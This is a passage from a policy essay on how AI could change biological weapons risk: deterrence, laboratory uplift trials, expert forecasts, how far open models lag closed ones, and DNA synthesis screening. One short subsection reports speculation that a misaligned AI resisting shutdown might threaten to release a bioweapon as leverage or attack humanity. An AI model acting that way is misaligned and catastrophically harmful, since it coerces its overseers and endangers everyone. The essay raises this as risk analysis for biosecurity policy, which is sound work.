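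AI might also weaken the blowback objection. Curran and Eyal consider a "doomsday" device that would make a threat believable by releasing a weapon automatically. They reject it because false alarms would be disastrous, so any sane owner would keep a way to switch it off, and rivals would know this. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI might allow people to make commitments they cannot revoke, such as a promise to retaliate after an attack even at great harm to themselves. Blackmailers could use the same technology. A ruler whose army and factories run without people would also lose less when the people fall ill. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't draw these last two conclusions, and both depend on technology that may arrive after the transition period.

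### AI systems acting against their developers

A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people who made it, might try to disempower them. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half saw at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

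An AI system cannot catch a disease, so blowback would not restrain it in the usual way. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a system trying to avoid being shut down could gain a strong negotiating position just by threatening to release a biological weapon. Snyder-Beattie raised the possibility that a system might gamble on attacking humanity and rebuilding afterwards, attacking again if the first attempt failed. They do argue for a link between seeking power and using a biological weapon, but only in a few sentences of conversation, which Wiblin called "a bit speculative".

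The main weakness in the idea that an AI system might start an epidemic on its own is that today's systems need people. Somebody has to keep the power stations and chip factories running, so an epidemic that removed those workers would also stop the computers. This objection weakens as robots take over the work, so the danger comes later than the one from terrorists. It could come sooner if a person deliberately builds or instructs a system to cause harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention ChaosGPT, which its creators set up to be malicious shortly after the release of GPT-4. In such a case, the system only adds to the abilities of a person who already wants to cause harm.

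### Deterrence by denial

A would-be attacker who weighed up the options would go ahead only if

p × (G − B) > C + q × L.

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the attacker would gain from success, and B is the blowback. C is the cost of trying, q is the chance of being identified, and L is the loss from the punishment that would follow. The calculation shows which term each form of deterrence affects, though nobody planning mass murder literally does it.

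Deterrence by punishment, familiar from the nuclear age, works by making q × L large. Biberman doubts that it can work for new biological weapons. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but people might not notice a biological attack for some time and might never prove who was responsible, which makes q small. Deterrence by denial reduces the other side of the inequality, because masks, clean air and fast vaccines lower an attack's chance of success and the damage a successful one would do.

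An apocalyptic cult may not count its own deaths as a loss, so blowback and punishment do little to deter it. Denial can still discourage it, because even people who want to end the world have limited time and money and would prefer a plan that works. Coup plotters already expect prison or death if they fail, so further punishment adds little deterrence. States have the most to lose and are the easiest to deter by any method. Snyder-Beattie thinks that good defences might also make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems, since these could at least estimate an attack's chance of success.

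Defences that also deter attackers reduce the risk in two ways, by making each attempt less likely to succeed and by reducing the number of attempts. If ten attempts each had a 10% chance of success, the expected number of successes would be one. Defences that cut the chance to 2% would lower that number to 0.2. If they also persuaded six of the ten attackers not to try, it would fall to 0.08.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in Bertherat and colleagues' collection, thinks that relying on denial could make matters worse. Her conditions for a credible defence include rapid detection, a health system that can cope with a long emergency, a drug industry that can respond quickly, good coordination between levels of government, and a cooperative public. COVID-19 showed that the United States had none of these. A government that claims to be ready when it is not may encourage people to test the claim, and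 one that puts its army in charge of biodefence may look as if it is developing weapons. She would rather dissuade people from starting weapons programmes by publicising how often past ones failed. As evidence, she quotes a 1999 memo in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that the enemy had drawn his attention to biological weapons by repeatedly saying they were simple to produce and very difficult to defend against.

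That memo also supports the other side. If al-Qaeda was interested partly because defence seemed so difficult, then some terrorists do pay attention to defences, and real defences should put them off. Her conditions mostly describe a response that begins after a release. Air filters that are already running do not need a drug industry, though they still need a cooperative public, as masks do. Her objection applies most strongly in the early years of the transition, when defences are weak by definition and boasting about them would be a bluff. Dissuasion may become less effective later, because it works well only while biological weapons remain as hard to make as she says, and AI may change that. She also advises governments to make their improvements through civilian health agencies, which would help under either policy.

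### When unequal defences raise the risk

The inequality contains a warning, because defences can also reduce B. An attacker who is safe at home has less to fear from starting an outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 60 by releasing a contagious disease and lose 100 when it came back, and that good defences cut the harm to whoever has them by 90%:

| Who has good defences | Attacker's gain | Attacker's blowback | Net result for the attacker |
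|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| The attacker only | 60 | 10 | +50 |
| The target only | 6 | 100 | −94 |
| Both | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Only the second arrangement makes an attack worthwhile. When both sides have the same defences, the gain and the blowback shrink in the same proportion, so an attack that wasn't worthwhile before still isn't. A desperate state with 150 to gain would net 50 without defences but only 5 if both sides had them, which might not cover the cost of a weapons programme.

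The Course Correct describes a similar danger, arising in a different way, in the rest of its invented example about invading a neighbour. Countryland, which must outspend its neighbour Nationplace by 3:1 to seize half of its territory, also has a second rival, Stateground. Nationplace can attack Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland must spend on defence, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, which means that Countryland and Nationplace would both rather attack than defend. Countryland therefore spends billions on impenetrable walls along its borders, which improves the second ratio to 1:1. The product becomes 3:1, and this conflict now favours defence.

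However, Stateground has the unused stockpile of contagious weapons, and the walls remove much of its fear of blowback. The essay gives the conflict between Countryland and Stateground an illustrative ratio of 1:50 after the walls go up, and the geometric mean of the two conflicts' ratios is about 1:4. The walls make Countryland safer from one neighbour but leave the three countries as a whole more inclined to attack.

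The target builds the walls in this example. They keep an outbreak inside Countryland but don't protect the people who live there, so they reduce the blowback on the attacker without reducing its gain. This is the second row of the table, even though the attacker has built nothing. The same reasoning applies to closed borders, but not to masks and clean air, which would protect Countryland's own population and move it to the third row. The essay suggests that Countryland might ally with Stateground, and notes that the problem may disappear if the walls let many people through. It also says that in some conflicts, such as those with lone bioterrorists, the good side is always the defender. Blowback hardly deters attackers of that kind, or AI systems, so unequal defences would remove little deterrence.

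The essay does not consider what would happen if everyone had the same protection. Stateground would then have less to fear from an outbreak but also little to gain by starting one, so equal access to masks and filters would remove most of the danger in the story. Vaccines are harder to equalise, because an attacker could prepare a vaccine against its own weapon in advance, while nobody else had one. Curran and Eyal point out that, oddly, better vaccines make a deliberate pandemic more likely beyond a certain level of effectiveness. They doubt that any state could secretly vaccinate its whole population, and a vaccine that saved 97% of people would still leave three million dead in a country of 100 million if everyone caught the disease. A government facing the destruction of its people might accept that. A small faction would be left with a ruined country, but it would need to protect only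 a few hundred members, which is much easier to hide.

During the transition, defences are bound to be unequal, because rich countries will buy them first. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a state with truly effective missile defences could launch a nuclear first strike without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the defences were finished. A government that suddenly fitted its entire population with respirators could cause similar alarm, especially if it had bought them in secret. It could reduce the alarm by announcing its purchases and offering the same equipment to its rivals. Although sharing missile defences with an enemy makes a country's own missiles less useful, sharing respirators would cost money without reducing its protection, since a disease that spreads less abroad is also less likely to arrive at home.

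## Estimating when AI makes attacks feasible

A cult, a trained microbiologist and a government would gain from AI at different times, so the transition period has several starting dates. Setting each date also requires a standard for what counts as feasible. For example, an analyst might count attacks as feasible for novices from the year when a quarter of people without laboratory training could complete the essential work with AI, compared with a twentieth without it.

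The evidence is uneven. Researchers have run one large laboratory trial with novices, using models that are now old. Trials with trained people have been small and have tested only written work. No comparable trials exist for governments and other well-resourced groups, because researchers cannot enrol weapons programmes in experiments.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial than the Los Alamos pilot, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the ordinary internet, and the other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that block dangerous requests turned off. For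 eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so the result gives no reason to think that AI made people worse at the tasks.

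The trial could also have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

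The AI group did better on most of the other measures. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. In an analysis of all five tasks together, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a moderate reduction or more than a doubling.

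The same statistical model put the uplift for the whole core sequence at 1.3, well below the roughly 2.7 that would come from multiplying the per-task uplift of 1.4 across three tasks. One likely reason is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, so the successes are not independent.

The trial could overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, so a real novice would face more obstacles. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world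 effects. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Whether newer models would do better

Whether better AI advice would help depends on why the AI group failed. If the participants lacked manual skill or misjudged what they saw, better advice would change little. But if the advice was wrong, a more accurate model might have helped some of them succeed.

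Sceptics favour the first explanation, which was also the reasoning behind the Los Alamos pilot. They call the missing skill tacit knowledge, or know-how acquired by doing the work. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, similarly stressed how far a written procedure is from a working result. The trial gives this view some support, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and demonstrations may teach laboratory technique better than text can.

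The transcripts of the participants' conversations with AI support the second explanation. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Such errors are hard for novices to spot. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

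One surprising result from the trial also counts against the sceptics. More than half of the internet group grew cells without an expert or an AI model, although the task was expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a practised eye. The models' errors did the most damage in a task that required careful analysis, which is the sort of weakness that developers can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, but they studied only the advice and did not put new participants in a laboratory.

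Better accuracy could have a sudden effect. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if the advice on any of them is wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time would give entirely correct advice in about 12% of projects, and one that is right 98% of the time would do so in about 67%. Novices can notice some mistakes and try again, so the jump would be smaller in practice, but it is still a reason not to extrapolate linearly from the 2025 results.

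Most tests of newer models are written ones, known as benchmarks, and the scores are easy to misread. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 difficult questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. According to the Hindustan Times, the latest models score 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of the best virologists, but novices using AI models scored only 28%. The novices could not use much of the models' ability because they did not know what to ask or which answers to believe.

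AI helps more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as a group with only internet access. That is about three times the uplift that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task. Treating 4.16 as the increase in the number of people who could carry out an attack would therefore greatly overstate the danger.

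Some newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real research. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which combines biology with software work, the leading models match or exceed experts, and one older model also wrote and ran a working procedure on a laboratory robot. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses 149 changes that scientists made to published protocols during their own experiments, and tests whether models can make suitable changes for the same purposes. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34% and 47%. These results are much less impressive than the virology scores, but probably more relevant to daily laboratory work. Neither benchmark measures the proportion of experiments that would succeed.

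Later trials with people are scarce. The AI developer Reflection ran a small one before releasing its model Beam. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices using Beam wrote plans that scored lower than those of novices using Kimi K3, another company's model. The difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Both groups had AI, so the trial tests whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available, not how much AI helps compared with the internet alone. Reflection describes its laboratory trials as at an early stage. Until someone completes such a trial with 2026 models, the evidence on how novices perform in the laboratory will describe only the situation in mid-2025.

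### Trained people and well-resourced groups

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks the focus on novices is a mistake. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues divided potential attackers into five types, from novices through highly capable individuals to groups of increasing ability. They predicted that AI would help the middle types most, because novices would fail even with its help and the most capable groups could already cause great harm without it.

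In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he draws a comparison with AI coding tools, which help software engineers much more than people who have never written a program. He suspects that researchers study novices partly because undergraduates are numerous and cheap to recruit. Companies justified studying novices by assuming they would benefit first, but he sees no reason to expect that order.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people express uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI triples everyone's odds of success:

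| Attacker | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Trained person | 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 | 1.7 |
| Well-resourced group | 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 | 1.01 |

AI multiplies the novice's chance of success the most, but it adds by far the most percentage points to the trained person's chance. The gain in percentage points matters more for estimating the number of successful attacks, along with how many people of each kind try. AI would add more successes among novices than among trained people only if about 14 or more novices made an attempt for every trained person who did. The large number of novices is the best argument for continuing to watch them, but nobody knows how many would make an attempt for each trained person who did.

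Trials with trained people fit Moulange's prediction, although they involve written work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that an early OpenAI evaluation of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant benefit from GPT-4. Moulange described a steadily growing benefit in Anthropic's later trials with people at PhD level. Participants using a model from early 2025 did no better than the control group, and those using Claude Opus 4 did quite a bit better. Those using Claude Opus 4.5, released at the end of 2025, did so much better that the result came close to a danger threshold Anthropic had set in advance. He acknowledged that the samples were small, which makes each result uncertain, but the consistent trend is more persuasive than any single result.

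Evidence from actual use also points to skilled people. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) covers five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 that Anthropic judged could support weapons development. The cases it describes involve professional research, including one project linked to a military research institute. But such research can have legitimate purposes, and in one case Anthropic estimated that its models gave only limited uplift. Anthropic also sees only its own users, and is more likely to notice a long research project than a confused beginner.

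For the best-resourced states, the date when AI makes an attack feasible depends on what they want to make. Moulange notes that the Soviet programme could already produce pandemic viruses in the 1980s, so AI adds little to a similar state's ability to make known weapons. The same is not true of states that have not reached that level, and he gives North Korea as an example. He also worries that AI could help even Russia make something worse than any existing disease. The harder the project, the more resources an attacker needs before AI assistance can make it feasible.

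He expects the risk to rise greatly when AI systems can carry out biological work themselves instead of coaching a person through it. A single expert could then hand over the parts of a project outside their field. Novices might benefit too, since they would no longer need to recognise bad advice.

### What the developers have declared

In July 2025, OpenAI rated one of its models "High" for biological risk as a precaution. In its 2026 system cards, which describe each model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treats a first threshold as reached and a higher one, for novel weapons, as not reached.

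The first threshold, as Moulange describes it, is whether a model could meaningfully help a non-expert build a known biological threat. The higher one concerns weapons that do not yet exist, which would take far more scientific ability to build. A trained person trying to make a known weapon falls between the two. A model could help such a person a great deal while helping novices too little to reach the first threshold and remaining far from the second.

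A "High" rating means that a company can no longer rule out that novices could succeed with its model's help. Moulange notes that companies always phrase these decisions this way. Developers could once cite tests that their models failed as evidence of safety, but they lost that evidence when the models began to pass. A model may therefore be rated "High" well before anyone can show that it is dangerous.

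OpenAI announced its rating during the same summer that Hong and colleagues ran their trial, in which models, including OpenAI's, produced no significant uplift on the main measure. The rating and the trial result can both be reasonable. The trial's interval reaches 2.6, so it does not exclude meaningful help. A company that waits for proof before adding safeguards will add them too late, because they take months to develop, as Righetti argued for METR.

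Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons is weak evidence because the company is assessing its own product, and there is no laboratory trial in which expert teams attempt original work of this kind. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

### From ability to annual risk

Using estimated risk to date the start avoids some of these problems, because forecasters can consider motives and obstacles that laboratory trials leave out. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%. He said an expert panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute had reached about the same figure.

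In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast of 46 experts was a baseline risk of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Moulange's 1% to 2% therefore corresponds to the conditional estimate, and AI accounts for only about 1.2 percentage points of that 1.5%.

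His reading is defensible if the condition has come true, and on the virology test it has. But a later survey suggests that experts did not then raise their estimates as their earlier answers implied they would. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) after AI models had outscored the expert teams. The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is imperfect.

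Parry and colleagues also asked the group to predict the results of the Hong trial. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, and virologists overestimated more than superforecasters. After learning the real results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

The forecasters disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, 200 times as high. Over five years, an annual risk of 0.2% adds up to about 1%, and 1.5% adds up to about 7%. Both figures include accidental releases, and both are for an epidemic of 100,000 deaths. A catastrophe of 100 million deaths must be less likely.

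The report *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a partial check by modelling lone attackers, using historical cases and expert judgement. If AI gave the necessary laboratory skills to a further 10% of science graduates and helped them plan an attack, the model estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The result is close to the experts' conditional estimate, but it assumes that AI gives people the skills, an effect the Hong trial did not find.

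### Setting the dates

For novices, one possible standard is a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeed with AI and 5% without. Parry and colleagues found that this result would lead the median forecaster to raise the outbreak risk for 2028 to 0.7%. The same forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030, which puts the date for novices after 2030. That is probably too late, since they made the forecasts just after a disappointing result and the models' advice has improved since. A date between 2027 and the early 2030s seems more reasonable, though both ends of that range are very uncertain.

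Trials will be late to confirm that AI has made attacks feasible. Righetti reports that the Hong trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that developers released four leading models while it was running. He proposes holding such trials about every six months, but even then the results would describe models that people had already been using for some time.

The written trials suggest that AI began to give trained people meaningful help around the end of 2025, but without a laboratory trial, that is only the earliest plausible date. Governments that already know how to make biological weapons did not need AI, so for known weapons no starting date applies to them. For novel weapons, Anthropic's judgement would put the date after 2026, and a state might gain the ability without any public sign.

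## Estimating how long limits on access buy time

A new ability in a leading AI model reaches some would-be attackers later than others. Companies mostly run their most capable models on their own computers, where they can block dangerous requests and close accounts. These controls no longer keep the ability from attackers once another developer publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an adaptation buffer, because defenders who see what is coming can use it to prepare.

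### Why the buffer runs out

Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, starts from two opposite trends in cost. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Export controls on chips may therefore slow a country that wants the best model, but they do little about a person who only needs one good enough to help a novice. She writes that it is often only a couple of years before a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster runs on a gaming chip. An August 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is shorter still, at a year or less. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress.)

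She compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

This is her objection to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model files and building in safeguards. She thinks these controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper urged governments to also work on reducing the harm that a given ability does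 once it has spread.

Toner still supports limits that delay the spread of an ability by months or a year or two, provided that somebody uses the time. She concedes that the delay might be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly made models that people had already downloaded much more capable.

### Estimating the length

The end of a buffer can be estimated with a simple sum:

date of wide availability to attackers = date the ability appears in leading models + lag until an open model matches it + time for misuse to spread

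The length of the buffer is the sum of the last two terms. An open model, or open-weight model, is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The time for misuse to spread runs from publication to harmful use and includes finding the model, getting hardware that can run it and learning to use it well. Nobody has measured this time, but it is probably close to zero for a well-funded group and longer for a lone beginner.

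The buffer's starting date depends on which ability one has in mind. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), dates the first models to match its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions to 2024. If open models took less than a year to catch up, they could do the same by 2025, and that buffer has ended except for the time misuse takes to spread. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had begun by early 2025, when OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. If the relevant ability is reliable help in a laboratory, which the trial by Hong and colleagues did not find in mid-2025 models, the buffer may have started much later or may not have started.

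### How far open models lag behind

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to give an open model the same tests as older closed models, find the closed model with the nearest score, and count the months between their release dates. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of about three months.

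The lag can be quite different for a particular pair of models. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, eight months earlier. Both scores have margins of error of several points, so any match between two models is approximate.

AISI measured the lag on cyberattack tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network result less because it had fewer simulations. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months,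 so the lag on cyberattacks seems to have shrunk.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on cyber tasks, but one six months older overall. By October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, using Z.ai's next model.

| Who measured it | Ability | Lag |
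|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Nobody, as far as published work shows | Biology | Unknown |

The figure that matters most here, for biological ability, is missing. AISI warns that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but measured only how often it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

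*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the nearest evidence, a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and other leading open models did about as well. This suggests a short lag, but the best models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, so the test may hide real differences between them. The results for GLM-5.2 hint at a longer lag in biology, since the model was closest to the leaders in cyber tasks and further behind overall. A few months to a year is a reasonable estimate for biology, but it is a guess based on other fields.

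### Four months against two and a half years

Suppose a dangerous ability appears in a leading model today, an open model matches it in four months, and misuse begins immediately afterwards. If a government also starts a defence programme today and needs 30 months to finish it, the country is exposed for 26 months.

If the annual risk is 1%, a figure invented for illustration, the total risk over the 26 months of exposure is about 2.2%. Stretching the lag from four months to seven would lower it to only about 1.9%. Starting the programme a year before the ability appears, or delaying the spread of misuse by a year, would lower it to about 1.2%. To avoid any exposure, the government would have to start the programme 26 months before the ability appears.

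The lag is so much shorter than the programme that doubling it would still leave most of the gap. This is why Toner counts better forecasting as a way to lengthen the buffer. Defenders who know a year ahead which ability is coming have an extra year to prepare, even if the ability then spreads just as fast.

The example assumes that nobody can use the ability before an open model matches it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption. In his model, a well-resourced attacker may obtain a comparable model in some other way, such as by developing one, at an unpredictable time. Early access for selected defenders gives them an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the attacker gets a substitute and before the public release. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the probability of that is

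μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish (one divided by their average time in years), λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years. If the programme takes 2.5 years on average and the head start is four months, the probability is about 11%. Even if the developer never released the model publicly, it would rise only to about 30%, because the attacker would usually find a substitute first.

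Both figures are probably too high. An exponential distribution gives a programme that averages 2.5 years a one-in-eight chance of finishing within four months, but a programme that has to manufacture masks or refit buildings could not finish that quickly. The rate for attackers is also assumed rather than measured. For a task that takes six months on average, such as adapting existing software to a new threat, the same formula gives about 42%. A head start of a few months is much more useful for that kind of work than for construction.

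### What can lengthen the buffer

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. With his baseline numbers, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute after a year of restriction, but only 50% of ordinary defenders would, so restriction could delay defenders more than attackers. He does not conclude that developers should release everything, because people with few resources may have almost no other way to get a similar model, and an open release would give them nearly the full benefit at once. Limits on access delay cults and lone attackers the most and states the least.

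The most familiar limits are developers' safeguards, which include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running separate classifiers that block them, monitoring accounts and banning users. They work best on a model that the developer hosts. AISI notes that a developer who publishes a model permanently loses the ability to monitor it, update its safeguards or withdraw it. Safeguards also vary between developers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

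*BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse dangerous biology requests, also summarises how developers rate their own models. Google DeepMind rated Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below the level it considers critical for weapons of mass destruction, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached an earlier alert threshold, and the company added precautions to both models. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* notes that these ratings and the safeguards attached to them are mostly voluntary in the United States. A company under pressure from competitors could weaken them.

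Vetted access lets a developer offer a strong model's abilities to approved organisations while withholding them from the public. The developer first checks who an organisation is, what it wants to do and how it controls its own staff. *BioTIER* found little guidance on how to do this for researchers, since most policies assume that a model is either public or private.

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users, watches what happens and widens access later. Commey cites OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2, an early language model, as the standard example. Toner sees a similar benefit in the current practice of keeping the best models closed while open equivalents arrive months or years later. But that practice results from business decisions, and a company could abandon it at any time.

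Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can also limit access by screening orders. Gammack, who heads one such company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a provider checks each order for sequences associated with dangerous organisms or toxins. If it finds one, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening does not delay open models, but it can lengthen the time misuse takes to spread, whichever model an attacker uses. Neither safeguards nor screening is complete, so a capable and determined attacker may get past both.

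### The law on DNA screening in late 2026

Until recently, screening in the United States was largely what Gammack calls an "honor system". Many providers belong to an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and follow a common procedure. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that screen. This is why providers like Gammack's have asked the government to regulate them.

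On 5 November 2026 the US government published a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. According to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report relaying coverage in *Science*, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen their orders. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

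That schedule may be hard to keep because the National Institute of Standards and Technology has to put the policy into practice without enough money. There is a recent precedent for delay. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* on 2 October that the government had not yet issued the guidance it had promised for a broader US screening standard, which was due to apply from 13 October.

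The U.S. DNA screening policy covers only researchers with federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to cover the rest. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would do so by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make providers screen all orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A California bill, AB 1864, sought similar rules for that state.

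Neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom appears to have binding screening rules in force. The European Commission proposed duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, but these will not take effect until the European Parliament and the member states adopt them. The UK government asked providers to screen in guidance issued in October 2024, but compliance is voluntary.

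American rules could still affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to the American market, even without a treaty. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes that within the United States, approved suppliers will similarly screen every customer, not just those with federal grants. Both outcomes are plausible because a company may find one procedure simpler than two. But a supplier with no federally funded customers would have no reason to change.

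Screening therefore lengthens the buffer by an unknown amount, probably more after 2027 than before. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers it necessary but only one measure among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

### OpenAI's attempt to give defenders a head start

Vetted access can keep a model away from attackers and also give defenders an ability before others have it. OpenAI's biology programme is a prominent attempt to provide that head start. In its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI describes its aim as building defensive tools with trusted partners before "less responsible actors" can use similar abilities for harm.

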